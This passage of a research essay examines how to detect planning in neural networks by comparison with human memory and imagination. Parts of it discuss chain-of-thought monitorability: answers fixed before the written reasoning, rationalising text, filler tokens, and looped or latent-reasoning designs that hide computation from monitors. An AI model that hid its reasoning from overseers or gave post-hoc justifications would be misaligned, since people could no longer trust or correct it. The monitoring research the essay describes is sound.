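Each token in a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, goes back in at the first layer, so the model can continue from an intermediate result. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes this text as a form of working memory that transformers must use when a task needs enough sequential steps. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves limits on what any transformer, however trained, can do without the content of its chain of thought. On one such problem, open-weight reasoning models did no better than a baseline without that content.

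On easier problems, a model may write its reasoning after it has already decided on an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared predictions of a model's final answer from probes on its activations with predictions from a second model that read its written reasoning. On questions that mostly required recall, the probes could predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer long before the answer was apparent in its text. On graduate-level science questions, the two sets of predictions improved together.

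For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the rates at which the two improved was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on the harder questions its text was a less complete guide than DeepSeek-R1's.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that models often settle on an answer in a single step and then keep reasoning without changing that answer's probability. Stopping at that step shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little effect on performance. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) found that a probe could sometimes predict whether a model would use an external tool before the model had written any reasoning. Steering the model along the direction for that decision reversed its behaviour in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test. The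 written reasoning often justified the new decision.

An answer or a tool call is a single choice, so these results don't show that the models had hidden plans with many steps. They fit the view that a model can make an easy decision in its activations but has to write down some of its work when a problem needs a long series of steps. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* cautions that even then, the text may leave out other relevant reasoning.

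Models can also do more without writing out their reasoning than they used to. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve half of maths problems that take people about 3.5 minutes without written reasoning, and that this time horizon was doubling every nine months. At that rate it would reach about nine minutes by the end of 2026. This doesn't necessarily contradict the small gains on star graphs, because maths problems may reward knowledge and parallel work, and Xu and colleagues found that larger models improved more at handling many branches than long ones.

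*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, an earlier post by the same author, found that meaningless text such as "1 2 3" before the answer raised Opus 4.5's score on another set of maths problems from 45% to 51%. The filler gave the model more positions at which to compute, so the length of the text before an answer is a poor measure of how much reasoning that text contains.

Replay in a rat takes place over time, but a transformer has only a fixed number of layers in a single pass, which weakens the test of whether future steps appear in sequence or together. If the model writes out its reasoning, a probe at one token might find only one step because the others are already in the text. Researchers can probe both layers and written tokens as stages of a plan. They can also edit a written step to see whether the final choice changes. However, *Ceiling of a Task* points out that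 when damaged reasoning lowers a model's accuracy, the cause may be that the model reads the altered text badly.

### Loops and latent thoughts

Some newer designs let a model do more computation without producing more text. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times for each token. Other models feed their final activations back in as the next input without converting them into a word. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated how these designs affect the longest computation that people can't read. In the table, *L* is the number of layers, *T* the number of tokens, *C* the number of latent thoughts and *D* the number of activations at each position. The table omits constant factors.

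| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | *L* × (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Network with recurrent connections between tokens | (*L* + *T*) × log *D* |
| Transformer with unreadable latent thoughts | *L* × *C* × (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Model with an unreadable memory that lasts between queries | No limit from *L*, *T* or *D* |

A model with 60 layers that fed back 100 latent thoughts could pass information through 6,000 layers before it wrote a word. The model in the last row is the closest to a brain that plans during rest, because it could read its memory, work on the contents and store the result for later.

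A model capable of long hidden computation may not learn to use that capacity. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a construction in which one written token summarises many hidden steps. But ordinary training scores only the written tokens, so the steps between them may be hard to learn. Small recurrent models have learned to solve mazes and Sudoku, as *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) notes, so this difficulty can sometimes be overcome.

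Looped models may also differ less from ordinary models than their name suggests. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney and Arroyo, 2026) found that in many models each layer in the loop settles into a stable pattern, and that each pass repeats much the same stages as an ordinary model. A researcher looking for future steps in sequence should therefore compare the passes before the model settles. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) examines eight models pass by pass in this way, using their direct outputs instead of trained probes.

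This now matters for widely used models. According to Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, an anonymous source told The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looping. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny it but said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Gizmodo reports that Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decline to greater intelligence rather than changes in architecture. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) offers some support for this explanation, with evidence that models that are better at predicting text also tend to do more without written reasoning.

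### Placing oneself in time

When people imagine next week's dinner, they usually imagine being there. Tulving used the term "mental time travel" for this ability to project oneself into the past or future. In *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*, Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) distinguish mental time travel from replay, which repeats past experiences, and from "preplay", which simulates future ones in a limited setting. They argue that mental time travel draws on a much wider range of possible surroundings and ways of acting. By this standard, a maze network that represents its next six locations is capable of preplay at most.

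Detecting planning in a network doesn't require evidence that it represents itself as someone with a past, because it can choose actions by their predicted consequences without doing so. It may need to represent where it will be in a maze after three moves, but representing that position needn't involve a sense of self.

*Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* similarly argues that a brain can generate alternatives to the present without mental imagery, mental time travel or conscious awareness. Its example is a footballer who considers several plays in a split second without being aware of each one.

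Juliani and colleagues also distinguish access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning and for guiding speech and action, from phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience feels like. Patching can show that a plan guides a network's action, but not that having the plan feels like anything.

This difference has little effect on the five tests, which all measure representations and their effects. But it limits what researchers can borrow from human experiments that count the details in a description, because a language model could describe a holiday vividly without any plan. Researchers should therefore test what changes the model's choices rather than score such descriptions as evidence of planning.

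### Why parts might be shared

Memory and imagination may share parts in the brain because evolution adapted an existing memory system to a new use. Brain tissue also uses a lot of energy, so a second system might not have been worth maintaining. A neural network did not evolve this way, and what it learns depends on its design, its training data, the errors that training penalises, and any regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. If a network has spare components, training may put little pressure on it to use the same ones for recall and planning.

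On star graphs, how far ahead a transformer can plan depends heavily on its training. Small transformers can plan at least 15 steps ahead in one pass if they train on short problems as well as long ones. When Xu and colleagues trained a small transformer on problems of a single length, it failed at four steps. Larger models trained directly on branches of length six, seven or eight never did better than guessing, but training on shorter branches let the best of them handle length eight. The models could carry out the longer computation but couldn't discover it when training rewarded only a correct final answer.

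We can't infer that a network uses the same method as a brain just because it faces the same task. Jensen and colleagues' networks learned a code for each future step on a demanding task, but not reliably on easier ones.

Similar solutions do sometimes appear when a task favours them. On star graphs with at least three branches, the small transformer that succeeded concentrated its attention on the path back from the target. This makes sense because only one path leads back from the target, while ten branches may lead out from the centre. The Sokoban network also extends plans backward from targets, and Fang and Rajan's tree network seems to work backward from the reward. Because these networks have different designs, the structure of their tasks explains the similarity better than a common origin does. Task structure could also explain a resemblance between a network and a brain.

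The difference in origin mainly affects how to interpret a negative result when researchers ablate retrieval heads. If apparent planning survives, training may not have favoured using the same parts for retrieval and planning, and the network could still be planning. A positive result remains useful because it depends on the network's own behaviour, whatever caused the overlap.

Researchers can also test the explanation based on limited resources by training networks of the same design at several sizes and comparing how much recall and planning overlap. They cannot run an equivalent experiment on the evolution of the brain. If limited resources cause the overlap, it should be greater in smaller networks. All the networks would need to solve both tasks, and researchers should train several copies at each size because very small networks can separate two abilities by accident.

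### Scenes and abstract plans

People's simulations of the future can include faces, places and smells, but a network's plan may consist only of a direction to move in or a route to avoid. The plan may also be spread over many features or tokens, none of which represents all of it.

This weakens the test that uses a probe trained on present things to look for planned ones. A probe trained on pictures of a particular kitchen might not recognise a plan containing only the general idea of one. In a small example of this loss of detail, D'Alessandro and colleagues reduced their semantic network's capacity to its minimum, and its representations of different examples of the same digit converged on a single prototype. A network could store and use plans in this reduced form without keeping the details that a probe had learned to detect.

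A model's activations can also contain information at tokens other than the one a researcher examines. Boppana and colleagues found that ordinary linear probes, which read one token at a time, were near chance at predicting a reasoning model's final answer, while probes that learned which tokens to combine succeeded. A researcher who had tried only the first kind might have concluded that the model hadn't settled on an answer.

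Researchers can train probes for several levels of description, such as the next location, the branch that contains the goal, and whether a route is safe. They can also combine information across tokens, as long as the comparison probes that read only the input are equally flexible. Ablation may help where probes still fail.

People can also think about the future in abstract terms, so the comparison with neural networks is weakest for experiments on episodic simulation, in which people imagine specific events. Research on general knowledge or map-like memory may be a better guide to what a network's plans contain.

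### Is the analogy necessary?

A sceptic could accept all these responses and still argue that researchers don't need the comparison with human memory. Whether a network plans depends on what its representations cause, and researchers can investigate that with ordinary interpretability methods, without a theory of memory. Jenner and colleagues decided where to look in Leela by considering how it scores moves. Bush and colleagues derived their probes from the rules of Sokoban. Xu and colleagues detected planning with a task that had no shortcuts, then examined the small transformer's attention.

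The analogy also rules out few possible findings. Brains represent future steps both in sequence and all at once, so either result in a network would fit. Shared parts for planning and recall would fit too, and researchers could explain separate parts by the different origins of brains and networks. The advice to start with the memory parts excludes very little in a transformer, because every attention head retrieves information from some position. The analogy could also lead researchers to expect detailed scenes and overlook abstract plans.

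This is a strong argument against treating a resemblance to the brain as evidence of planning. The best reply is that the analogy is still useful for deciding where to look and which controls to run. Research on planning during rest suggests examining a model's stored context before it receives a question, which is where Fang and Rajan's tree network seems to do most of its planning. Research on prefrontal cortex suggests training a separate probe for each future step. Jensen and colleagues found a separate code for each step in networks after their theory of the brain had predicted it.

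Experiments on people also suggest at least one useful experiment on neural networks, the three-task ablation. Interpretability researchers already have the tools for it but have tended not to run it.

The sceptic is right that a careful researcher could have thought of the same experiment without reading about amnesia, and where an idea comes from doesn't affect whether an experiment supports it. To test whether the analogy saves time, two teams could search the same networks with equal computing budgets, one starting with the components that the memory research suggests and the other with those that ordinary methods rank as most important to the output. Some of the networks should plan and others should rely on habit, so that the teams could also count false alarms. This is a harder test of the analogy than a comparison with randomly chosen components, because ordinary methods already do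 better than chance. If the first team found no more plans and raised no fewer false alarms than the second, researchers could stop using the analogy but keep the controls.
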